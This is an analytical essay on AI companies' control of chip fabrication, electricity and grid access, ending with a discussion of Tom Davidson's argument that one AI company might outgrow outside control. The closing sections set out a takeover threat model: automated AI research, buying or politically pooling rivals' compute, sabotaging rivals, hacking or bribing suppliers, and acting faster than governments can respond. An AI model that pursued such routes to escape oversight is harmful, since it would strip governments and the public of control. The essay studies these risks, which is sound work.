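### How much independence Terafab could bring

Terafab will not reduce SpaceX's dependence on its suppliers in 2027. Musk hopes for a first test chip in May or June, but SpaceX will be buying far more from Nvidia by then. Tesla is also discussing a backup plan in which Intel would make Tesla's chips in its own factories if Terafab falls further behind.

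Musk's target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028 is probably too early. TSMC took more than three years in Arizona with a process it already knew, and a new team with a new process is unlikely to be faster. Useful quantities seem more likely in 2029 or 2030. The tax filings also suggest a later date, since most of the property in them arrives in the 2030s. The early output would probably go to Tesla's cars and robots and SpaceX's satellites, while SpaceX's data centers kept using Nvidia's chips.

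If everything went well, SpaceX and Tesla could make a large share of their own processors by the mid-2030s. They would then depend on ASML, Intel and perhaps a memory maker instead of Nvidia and TSMC. This would still make them more independent. If Nvidia stopped selling to SpaceX, no new processors would arrive, but if ASML stopped selling machines, those already in the plant could keep working, at least until they needed parts or service that only ASML provides. The owner would have some time to negotiate or find help, and during that time nobody else could decide how to divide up the plant's output.

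Terafab might also help its owners before it makes any chips, because Tesla could use the threat of making its own to seek better terms from TSMC or Samsung. But the threat works only if the suppliers believe Terafab can succeed, and they may not mind losing Tesla because other customers are waiting for their capacity.

Terafab could also fail. Its backers hope that doing every step in one place will cut the time to design a chip from 6–9 months to a few weeks, but they would have to learn several difficult industries at once. SpaceX warned investors that if Terafab falls short, the company may not be able to get enough AI chips elsewhere for its plans in orbit.

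### When a new fab helps or hurts rivals

Suppose TSMC has 90% of a market and another foundry has the remaining 10%. The HHI is 90² + 10² = 8,200. An AI company then builds a fab and takes 20%, while TSMC falls to 75% and the other foundry to 5%. The index falls to

$$75^2 + 5^2 + 20^2 = 6{,}050.$$

By this measure the market has become much less concentrated. But the AI company may use all its chips itself, which would still leave its rivals only two foundries to buy from. TSMC would then make 93.75% of the chips for sale, which are 80% of production, and the other foundry 6.25%. If the index covers only chips for sale, it rises to about 8,830.

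What matters to rivals is how many chips are left for them:

$$R = F + s - b,$$

where *F* is what the independent foundries produce, *s* is what the AI company sells to rivals from its own fab, and *b* is what it buys from the foundries. Suppose the foundries produce 100 units at first and the AI company buys 15 of them, leaving 85 for its rivals. The new fab could then lead to any of these outcomes, even if it sells nothing to others:

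| | Before | Fab adds to world output | Fab takes capacity from foundries | Same, but the owner keeps buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of TSMC | 90 | 93.75 | 75 | 75 |
| Output of the other foundry | 10 | 6.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Output of the new fab | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Bought by the AI company | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Left for rivals | 85 | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| HHI of all production | 8,200 | 6,050 | 6,050 | 6,050 |

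Rivals gain if the new fab adds to the world's output and its owner stops buying from the foundries, because they get the 15 units that the owner used to buy, even though the owner sells them nothing. They lose if the fab takes machines or engineers that the foundries would have used, and they lose most if its owner also keeps buying as before. The HHI is the same in all three cases. Rivals would do better in any of these cases if the fab sold to outsiders, so a sublease to TSMC could make Terafab more useful to SpaceX's competitors. But rivals could also lose in the longer run if the smaller foundry lost customers, gave up on advanced chips and left TSMC as the only seller.

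Terafab's effect on other AI developers depends largely on how many machines ASML can build. One hundred machines over four years would be 25 a year, or just over half of what ASML sold in 2025. If ASML expands enough to build them on top of its other orders, Terafab could free capacity at TSMC and Samsung for other developers. Otherwise, some of the machines will go to Terafab instead of the foundries those developers rely on.

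## AI companies and power plants

No company dominates electricity the way ASML dominates advanced lithography. Constellation, the largest private power producer in the United States, owns about 55 gigawatts of plants, roughly 4% of the country's generating capacity. Even if every producer were that large, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would be only about 420 for power generation, compared with 8,100 for advanced packaging. Producers can also choose among gas, nuclear, solar, wind and other plants, so a shortage of one type of equipment doesn't hold all of them back.

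A data center also needs power lines, and its developer has much less choice of those than of power plants. One utility usually owns all the lines in an area, which makes the local HHI 10,000. Electricity can go only where the lines have room for it, whereas chips can be flown anywhere within a day or two. A developer that can't get a connection in northern Virginia can use spare power plants in Texas only if it builds its data center in Texas.

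AI developers can often build data centers elsewhere, because a model can be trained almost anywhere that has power and a fast data link. A company that took every good site in one state couldn't stop rivals from building in another. But it could delay them, because few places have land, data cables and a strong grid connection ready to use, and preparing a new site can take years.

### Five ways to get electricity

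An AI company that owns its source of electricity has more control over its supply, but also more cost and work. The table is ordered from least control to most.

| Arrangement | Example | Capacity | What the AI company can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | SpaceX's Colossus 1 | 150 MW at first | How much to use, up to a limit |
| Power purchase agreement | Meta and the Clinton reactor | 1,121 MW for 20 years | Who gets the output it has bought |
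| Paying for a restart | Microsoft and Three Mile Island | 835 MW for 20 years | In effect, whether the plant reopens |
| On-site generation | SpaceX's gas turbines in Memphis | 247 MW | When the plant runs |
| Owning a power developer | Google and Intersect | 10.8 GW built or planned by 2028 | What to build, where and for whom |

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, approved 150 megawatts for Colossus 1 in November 2024, months after the data center had opened. A customer like Colossus 1 pays the utility's standard charges and waits for the utility to build the connection. In an emergency, the utility can ask the customer to use less power, or it can disconnect the customer.

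A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output without owning the plant. Under one such agreement, Meta will buy the output of Constellation's Clinton reactor in Illinois from June 2027. Constellation will run the reactor and send its power into the public grid, so the contract won't keep a Meta data center running if the grid operator cuts off its supply. The agreement mainly gives Meta a predictable price and Constellation a reliable income.

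In January 2026 Meta announced further nuclear deals for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. The power producer Vistra will supply almost 2.2 gigawatts from two existing plants in Ohio and add 433 megawatts by upgrading reactors. The rest depends on new designs from TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which has yet run a commercial reactor.

Meta has also moved into power trading. In late 2025 one of its subsidiaries applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, for permission to sell power at market prices. This would let Meta commit to buying a plant's entire output and resell what it doesn't need. Such a commitment makes it easier for the plant's builder to get a loan. Google has had similar permission since 2010. FERC gives this permission only to sellers that can't push up prices by themselves, so having it is poor evidence that a company controls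 a market.

### Paying for plants that would not otherwise run

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Constellation closed in 2019 and now calls the Crane Clean Energy Center. The deal gave Constellation a reason to spend about $1.6 billion on repairs, though Microsoft isn't paying for them directly. The federal government lent $1 billion towards the project. Constellation expects the reactor to supply 835 megawatts from 2027, ahead of its original schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). In late September, Constellation was still seeking changes to the reactor's operating licence.

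Microsoft and Google are both backing reactor restarts. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the total capacity of the three American restarts at 2.25 gigawatts.

Google is also paying for more output from existing reactors. In October 2026 it signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation that supports 890 megawatts of upgrades at 11 reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion. Amazon signed a smaller agreement with Constellation at about the same time. Together the two agreements support almost 1.1 gigawatts of extra capacity (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

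### Owning the plant or its builder

SpaceX has used gas turbines at Colossus 1 since the data center opened. For a time the company, then called xAI, ran them without air permits. The county's health department considered temporary turbines exempt, but environmental groups disputed that. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. The company also sought permission for 41 more, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its newer data centers.

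SpaceX has its own turbines, so it doesn't need a utility's consent to start up, but it still needs gas from a pipeline and a permit from a regulator. The turbines also add to SpaceX's influence over Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1 and relies on SpaceX for part of its electricity as well as its chips.

Google's parent, Alphabet, went further in December 2025 by agreeing to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centers side by side, for $4.75 billion in cash plus assumed debt. The deal left out Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its assets in California, so Google was mainly buying future projects and a team that knows how to get them built. Under a power purchase agreement, Google would have to wait for someone to offer it a suitable plant, but with Intersect it can choose the site, order the equipment and decide which project comes first.

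OpenAI has bought much less control. In January 2026 it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds power plants and data centers. SB Energy plans a 10-gigawatt campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, with at least 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation. The campus would be several times the size of any data center now running, and it may well end up smaller than planned. OpenAI's stake gives it an interest in the project but no power to decide who will use the campus.

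### What one campus takes from a region

The Ohio site is in the territory of PJM, the largest American grid operator. PJM runs the grid and the power market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks, which is called firm capacity. For the year that starts in June 2027, PJM secured about 146 gigawatts, including plants that some utilities provide for themselves. A campus that draws 1 gigawatt would therefore use

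$$\frac{1}{146} \approx 0.7\%$$

of the region's firm capacity. This seems harmless, but PJM had nothing to spare. The auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM needed for a reliable supply, according to FERC (2026). One more campus that nobody had planned for would increase the shortfall by about 15%.

Firm capacity would cost the campus little compared with its revenue. The auction reached its price cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, so 1 gigawatt of firm capacity would cost about $120 million a year. Under the June terms of the Colossus rental, Anthropic paid about $46,000 a year for each chip. Colossus 1 draws about 1.36 kilowatts per chip, so at the same rent a 1-gigawatt campus would bring in about $34 billion a year. The firm capacity would cost less than half a percent of that, so even a much higher price wouldn't persuade the owner to give up the campus's grid connection.

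Other customers feel the cost more, because everyone in the auction pays the same price. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, including some not yet built. Households pay part of this through their electricity bills.

The main harm to a rival developer is delay. If the first campus takes the last spare capacity on the local power lines, a second one must wait for an upgrade. Under PJM's older rules, a large data center that wanted full service probably had to wait until every upgrade it needed was finished, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. If the wait were 18 months, the second campus would miss about $50 billion in rent at the Colossus rate. Its real loss would be much smaller, because it could put off buying chips and might get better ones later. But the first campus's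 owner would have had a gigawatt of compute during those 18 months, and no later payment can make up for lost time in a race to develop better models.

The second developer could shorten its wait by building elsewhere or by accepting occasional cuts in supply. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if it were flexible enough to give up 0.25% of its annual use, equivalent to about 22 hours a year without grid power. Batteries or backup generators could cover that gap. If they are right, much of the scarcity comes from a rule that grids must be able to supply every new customer in full during the year's hour of highest demand.

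### Places in the queue

Power plants need grid connections too, and they can wait years for one. PJM studies new plants in rounds to find out which upgrades they require. The reactor developer Oklo missed a round and said this would delay its 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*. FERC refused to put the project back in the round.

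Constellation could get around a similar delay because it owned another power plant. The Crane reactor should be ready in 2027, but PJM found that the grid upgrades for it might not be complete until after 2030. Constellation asked to transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights, enough for about nine-tenths of the reactor's output, from Eddystone, an old plant near Philadelphia that it had planned to partly close. FERC agreed in June, as World Nuclear News reports in *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

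FERC found that the transfer wouldn't harm anyone else, and the transfer should bring Crane's power to other customers sooner. But a newcomer without an old plant couldn't have made the same request. In January, FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) had also approved a faster process for transferring grid rights from closing plants to their replacements. A retiring coal or gas plant could therefore be worth more to an AI company for its grid connection than for its generators.

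The queue of data centers waiting for power is hard to measure because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts for the expected growth. Analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) say the target could fall to as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new customers. A fall of more than 90% would suggest that many of the expected projects were speculative or counted twice. That would make a long-run shortage less likely, but requests for projects that are never built can still delay real ones.

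FERC has proposed that applicants pay non-refundable fees, show that they are ready to build and disclose any parallel requests, according to the law firm Steptoe. Such rules discourage hoarding, and Virginia's requirement that large customers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve should have a similar effect. However, a hyperscaler can afford to pay for capacity it won't use for two years, while a small developer probably can't.

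### Data centers beside existing plants

A data center may get power fastest by connecting directly to a power plant instead of the public grid. In March 2024 Amazon paid Talen Energy, the main owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, $650 million for a data center campus beside the plant. The plant was to supply the campus directly with up to 960 megawatts.

Such an arrangement, called co-location, saves power plants and data centers time, but their neighbours object to it. Customers who had been getting the plant's power must now get it elsewhere, probably at a higher price. The data center might also avoid paying for the grid, because utilities charge for power lines according to how much power a customer takes from them. The utilities AEP and Exelon estimated that Amazon's arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs onto others. Talen replied that a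 data center that doesn't use the grid shouldn't have to pay for it.

Talen's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a data center beside a plant still relies on the grid to keep the plant's output steady and may need backup power from the grid when the reactor stops for refuelling. But the objection that co-location takes power from other customers would apply equally if Amazon built the same campus 50 miles away and bought the same amount of power over the grid.

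In November 2024 FERC refused to let the Susquehanna plant's direct supply to Amazon grow from 300 to 480 megawatts, because PJM hadn't justified the special terms. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen, the plant's owner, agreed on a larger deal of up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042 and planned to move the supply onto the grid. Amazon will have to help pay for the lines, but it will take about three-quarters of the plant's output, twice as much as in the original plan. FERC's refusal protected other customers from the grid charges but didn't keep the plant's power for them.

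### What FERC and PJM have decided

In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's terms for co-located data centers were unclear and inconsistent, and failed to allow for customers able to limit what they take from the grid (FERC, 2025). FERC ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of service. An interim service, which PJM may interrupt, lets a data center start before the upgrades needed for full service are finished. A data center can also reserve a fixed amount of firm supply, or choose a cheaper supply that PJM cuts first when power is short.

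For example, a 1-gigawatt campus that gets 900 megawatts from the plant next door could reserve only 100 megawatts of firm supply from the grid. It would pay for a tenth of the capacity that full service requires, but if the plant failed, the campus would have to shut down most of its chips.

FERC settled many of the details in June 2026, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains. A campus must install equipment that stops it from taking more power than it has reserved, and it loses access to the new services after a second failure to obey PJM's instructions. It can't switch from the firm to the interruptible service for five years. Every campus must also help pay to keep the grid stable and restart it after a blackout, even if it takes no energy from the grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large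 Electric Loads*. A plant that switches from supplying the grid to supplying a campus must pay for any grid upgrades PJM then needs to keep service reliable, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

FERC also limited an older way of avoiding grid charges. Customers could previously subtract all their on-site generation from the demand that determines their bill. Now they can subtract only 50 megawatts at one location, so a 1-gigawatt campus on ordinary full service would pay for at least 950 megawatts, however much power it generated. Under PJM's proposal, generators with contracts in place by December 18, 2025 could keep the old terms until those contracts end. This exemption is fair to companies that invested under the old rules, but it gives early entrants a cost advantage over later ones, possibly for decades.

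These rules will take time to have an effect. PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. FERC also told PJM and five other grid operators to justify or improve how they connect large customers. FERC (2026) suggested defining these customers as new sites that need 50 megawatts or more. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM still didn't settle who pays for wider grid upgrades, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

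PJM wanted to require large customers to either bring their own capacity or accept cuts when power was short, according to RTO Insider. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). A data center in PJM can therefore still connect without bringing a new plant, unless its state or utility decides otherwise.

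On November 16 PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint review could match a new data center with a new plant nearby and avoid some of the upgrades each would need alone. Missing a round would also be less of a setback. The joint review wouldn't speed up construction of any lines still needed.

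### When a new power plant helps others

If a company adds a new power plant for each new data center, other customers have about as much power as before. Households can even get extra supply when they most need it, if the plant connects to the grid and the data center can reduce its use at peak times. Google's reactor upgrades and the Crane restart both add to PJM's supply, which also benefits rival developers in the region.

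The benefit of new power plants depends on when they start running. TerraPower's first reactors for Meta might start as early as 2032. If Meta opened a 1-gigawatt data center in 2028 and relied on those reactors to offset it, everyone else would have a gigawatt less for at least four years. A company can therefore keep a promise to match all its demand with new power and still make the current shortage worse.

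A contract with an existing plant generally adds no generating capacity, but it can keep a plant from closing. Clinton lost money for years, and the state subsidy that kept it open ends in 2027. If it would otherwise have closed, Meta's contract preserves over a gigawatt for the grid. Susquehanna was not at risk of closing, so Amazon's contract mostly changes who gets the power. The effect of a contract depends on what would have happened to the plant without it, which only the plant's owner knows with any confidence.

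New on-site plants can also leave other buyers with fewer turbines, because turbine makers have long waiting lists. If SpaceX takes 41 turbines that a utility would otherwise have received, the total supply of electricity doesn't grow, just as a new chip factory doesn't increase the total supply of chips if it takes lithography machines that TSMC would otherwise have received. But turbine makers are expanding, and large advance orders help them do so.

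Requiring every developer to supply its own power would protect households but might favour the largest companies. A 1-gigawatt gas plant costs roughly $2 billion to $2.5 billion at recent prices. This is less than a tenth of the cost of the data center it would power, so the money alone shouldn't stop a developer that can afford the chips. Getting turbines, a gas pipeline and permits on time may be harder, and Google can now give that job to Intersect.

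The evidence that AI companies are using power plants to hold back rivals is weak. Their plants and contracts cover a small part of the American supply, much of it from projects that may never be built, and most of the deals have an obvious business purpose. Good sites with early grid connections are a better source of advantage. A company that secured several of them in 2024 could be a year or more ahead of an equally rich rival in 2027, without refusing to sell anything to anyone. That lead shrinks as utilities build new lines, unless the company uses it to secure the next round of sites as well.

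### Bargaining with towns and counties

Before an AI company builds, it has a strong bargaining position with local governments because it can take its jobs and taxes elsewhere. It can ask for tax relief, quick permits or a secret agreement, and a small county with few other offers may find it hard to refuse. Some places do refuse. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center project linked to Amazon after protests about water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, where the council had no authority over the site.

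The company has less bargaining power once it has built a data center and its turbines, because it can't move them and the local government can refuse a permit for the next expansion. The publisher could exploit the owner of an installed printing press in the same way. But by then the government may depend on the company's taxes.

Loudoun County, Virginia, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centers, but they belong to many companies, so none could do the county great damage by leaving. A poor rural county with a single 10-gigawatt campus would be in a much weaker position. If the campus also generated its own power, the local utility could no longer threaten to cut it off. The county could still take the owner to court or withhold permits, but it could lose most of its budget if the owner responded by closing the site.

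## Could one company grow beyond outside control?

A county that depends on a single campus can still turn to its state, the national government and the courts, all of which are far stronger than any company today. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, only 0.6% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI could let one country, or even one company, produce more than everyone else combined. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely for a company.

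### Davidson's argument

The company would start by automating AI research before its rivals do. Its AI systems would improve the next generation, which would improve the one after that. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion, because better software could drive it even without new chips. The company might be far ahead within months.

The company would then have to turn a temporary lead into a near-monopoly. The simplest way would be to buy most of the world's compute. Investors might give it more money than its rivals because its demonstrations were much better, or its superior software might earn more from each chip. Davidson adds that the company might lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. By then AI would do nearly all the world's thinking, so a company that ran nearly all the good AI would control nearly all of that work.

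The company would also need factories, machines and power plants, because thinking alone doesn't make steel or electricity. It couldn't buy enough of them, so its AI systems would have to design and direct robots and factories that make more robots and factories. Governments would have to let it keep growing. Davidson imagines the company lobbying hard, fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government too reliant on its services to stop it.

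Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would have a 1 in 16 chance of working.

Davidson's target is more than half of the world's capital because of how he expects growth to work after AGI, or AI that can do essentially any work people can do. Today an economy can't quickly turn its output into more workers, because people take decades to grow up. With AGI it could, by building chips and robots. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ reaches

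$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. But companies and countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. If the leader had only a quarter of the world's output, everyone else could trade among themselves and outgrow it. With more than half, it could stop trading and still pull away.

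### How long the growth would take

Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. He generously gives the company $1 trillion of capital, and then nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubled every month, then in trillions of dollars it would reach

$$1 \times 2^9 = 512,$$

which is more than everyone else has. However, Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would double only about once a year. Going from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, or nearly nine years.

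| Doubling time | Starting with $1 trillion | Starting with $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.6 months | 10.6 months |
| Three months | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| One year | 8.6 years | 10.6 years |

These times assume that the rest of the world builds nothing. If its capital grew 3% a year, a company with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every year would need nine years to catch up. The company would never catch up if the rest of the world's capital grew as fast as its own.

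The doublings could also get faster. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* pointed out that the company could start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months and still finish in nine months if the doubling time halved with every three doublings.

Davidson later added a note that the company's chances were better than he had first thought. He had based his analysis on the robots and factories that AI could design immediately after AGI. He now thinks he should have used the ones AI could design at the end of the intelligence explosion, when software has stopped improving quickly. Rivals would then catch up in AI. If they still owned more factories, they would learn more from running them, improve their machines faster and stay ahead. So the company would have to overtake them in factories before they caught up in AI, but until then it would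 have AI far beyond AGI and more time to experiment with robots.

In the same discussion, Davidson suggested that the most plausible cases involve a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a one-month doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. To reach $400 trillion in that time, the company's capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

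### How much AI research AI already does

The evidence for the first step has become much stronger since Davidson wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated how much of the company's research its own model does. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and had Claude rate them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

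A model's rating of its own contribution is not fully reliable, and the share of tasks AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so the actual speedup could be higher.

Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

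METR's rough estimate of Anthropic's current pace of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The figure may be lower because other companies fit their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's older models may also have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look too fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

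The report changed several forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather use it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most confident of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

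The forecast moved this far because of one report about one company, so it could move back. The group has also overestimated the speed of AI progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Even so, some company will probably automate most AI research within a few years. It is less clear whether its rivals will do so soon afterwards, which matters for Davidson's argument.

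### Rivals a few months behind

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months puts a company further ahead. Progress is now twice as fast as it was, so a rival three months behind is missing six months of progress at the old pace. If AI made research ten times as fast, the rival would be missing two and a half years. Davidson gives a similar example for whole economies. If two economies grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where they double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

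That makes a near-monopoly on AI conceivable even without a very long lead, but the company would still have to get the compute. In late 2025 no developer used more than about a tenth of the world's supply, and some of the largest owners of compute were competing developers. If the world spends $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2027, buying just over half of the new supply would cost more than $500 billion, over four times what Anthropic kept from its sale of shares. A clear technical lead might attract that much money, but owners who saw that one company was about to dominate AI would demand a very high price or keep their chips.

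The leading company might also use politics to gain its rivals' compute without buying it. A co-author of *AI 2027* suggested in the LessWrong discussion that the company could persuade the government to pool all American compute in one project to beat China. The leader would effectively take over its rivals' compute if the smartest AI then ran on most of the chips.

Davidson is most unsure whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. He thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to copy just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Davidson considers the spread of technology less of a problem for a single company than for a country, because one company can restrict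 its sales more easily than a country full of competing companies can. But selling AI is also the company's most obvious way to pay for factories.

The *AI 2027* co-author replied that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than usual, German engineers who spend a year taking apart its robot will learn to build something long obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that having the product to study gives their AI a head start. They disagreed mostly about how good the followers' AI would be in the critical months. Davidson accepted that the engineers might well be too slow if their AI were six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion. But they could get equally good AI once the explosion slowed, and would still have time to catch up if building the factories took years.

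RAND, a research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about AGI in general. Economists who study earlier technologies expect rivals to invest and imitate until they catch up with the leader. Others think AGI might let a leader entrench itself permanently. So far the evidence favours the first view, because no company has kept a large lead in AI for long.

### Factories that build factories

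No physical industry comes close to doubling every month. xAI built its first Colossus site quickly, but with chips and turbines from companies that had spent years learning to make them. A company in Davidson's scenario would also have to reproduce those companies' factories and the machines inside them. Even Terafab will buy its lithography machines from ASML.

RAND simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could raise growth by about 3.8 percentage points. With that increase, an economy growing 3% a year would double in about ten and a half years. The simulation covers a whole economy rather than one company's robots, and researchers have little evidence to draw on when they model superhuman AI. But even Davidson's one-year doubling time is far shorter than any in the historical record.

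Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. Davidson imagined an AI leader that needs ASML's knowledge to build better lithography machines. ASML would have a strong bargaining position because it could wait six months and make the deal with a rival. The *AI 2027* co-author thought the leader could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or going straight to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that this would save enough time. ASML keeps much of its knowledge in its employees' heads and on computers without an internet connection, and its factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build.

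Bargaining by others could keep the company from owning nearly everything, however fast it grew. Suppose suppliers, landowners and tax authorities together keep a fraction *s* of all the capital that the new factories create. As the new economy outgrows the old one, the company's share of the world's capital approaches 1 − *s*. If the others keep 60%, the company can never own more than 40%, even if the new economy doubles in a week. To own nearly everything, the company would need AI that was very good at negotiation as well as engineering, or it would have to seize what it couldn't buy.

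### Whether governments would stand aside

Davidson expects governments to have strong national security reasons to intervene, because a company that mass-produces robots could also make weapons. His essay otherwise sets military force aside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to this omission, arguing that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but replied that a huge economic lead would probably bring technology able to disable an opponent's nuclear weapons.

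The objection seems stronger for a company than for a country. A company has no army and operates in a country that has one, so its own government could stop it long before a foreign government needed to. But its government would have to act in time, and Davidson's scenario depends on a speed that would leave few months for hearings and lawsuits.

A government would also have to know what was happening. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to keep it from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't accelerated, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to believe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already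 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A government that relied on public information might learn about an intelligence explosion months late, although a company would find it much harder to hide the construction of thousands of factories.

### Independence without outgrowing anyone

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats an extreme concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome. A company could escape most outside restraint well before that point, without owning half the world's capital, if other people needed it more than it needed them.

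Every large project so far has needed workers' cooperation. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile on extreme power concentration, told 80,000 Hours that people's labor is valuable and nobody can take it from them. A government can lock people up, but it can't easily make them do good work. Even a very rich employer can't fully solve this with money, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. Hadshar doesn't expect these limits to apply to AI.

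Hadshar makes this argument about workers and citizens. The extension below to a company's suppliers and customers is an inference from her argument and from the idea that power over others comes from their dependence.

Workers still have a lot of influence, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. That threat would have meant little if AI systems had been able to do their work. As of late 2026, no frontier developer can replace its staff this way, since Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research with full autonomy. But the share of that research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so researchers may not keep this influence for long.

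A supplier's refusal to sell harms a company only from when its stocks run out until it finds a replacement. If a data center has a month's supply of spare parts and needs three months to find another source, it can't run at full capacity for two months. A company can shorten that gap by holding larger stocks, keeping a second supplier or making the part itself. Owning a power plant or chip factory is the most expensive option, and it often only replaces one dependence with a milder one, such as dependence on ASML instead of Nvidia in Terafab's case.

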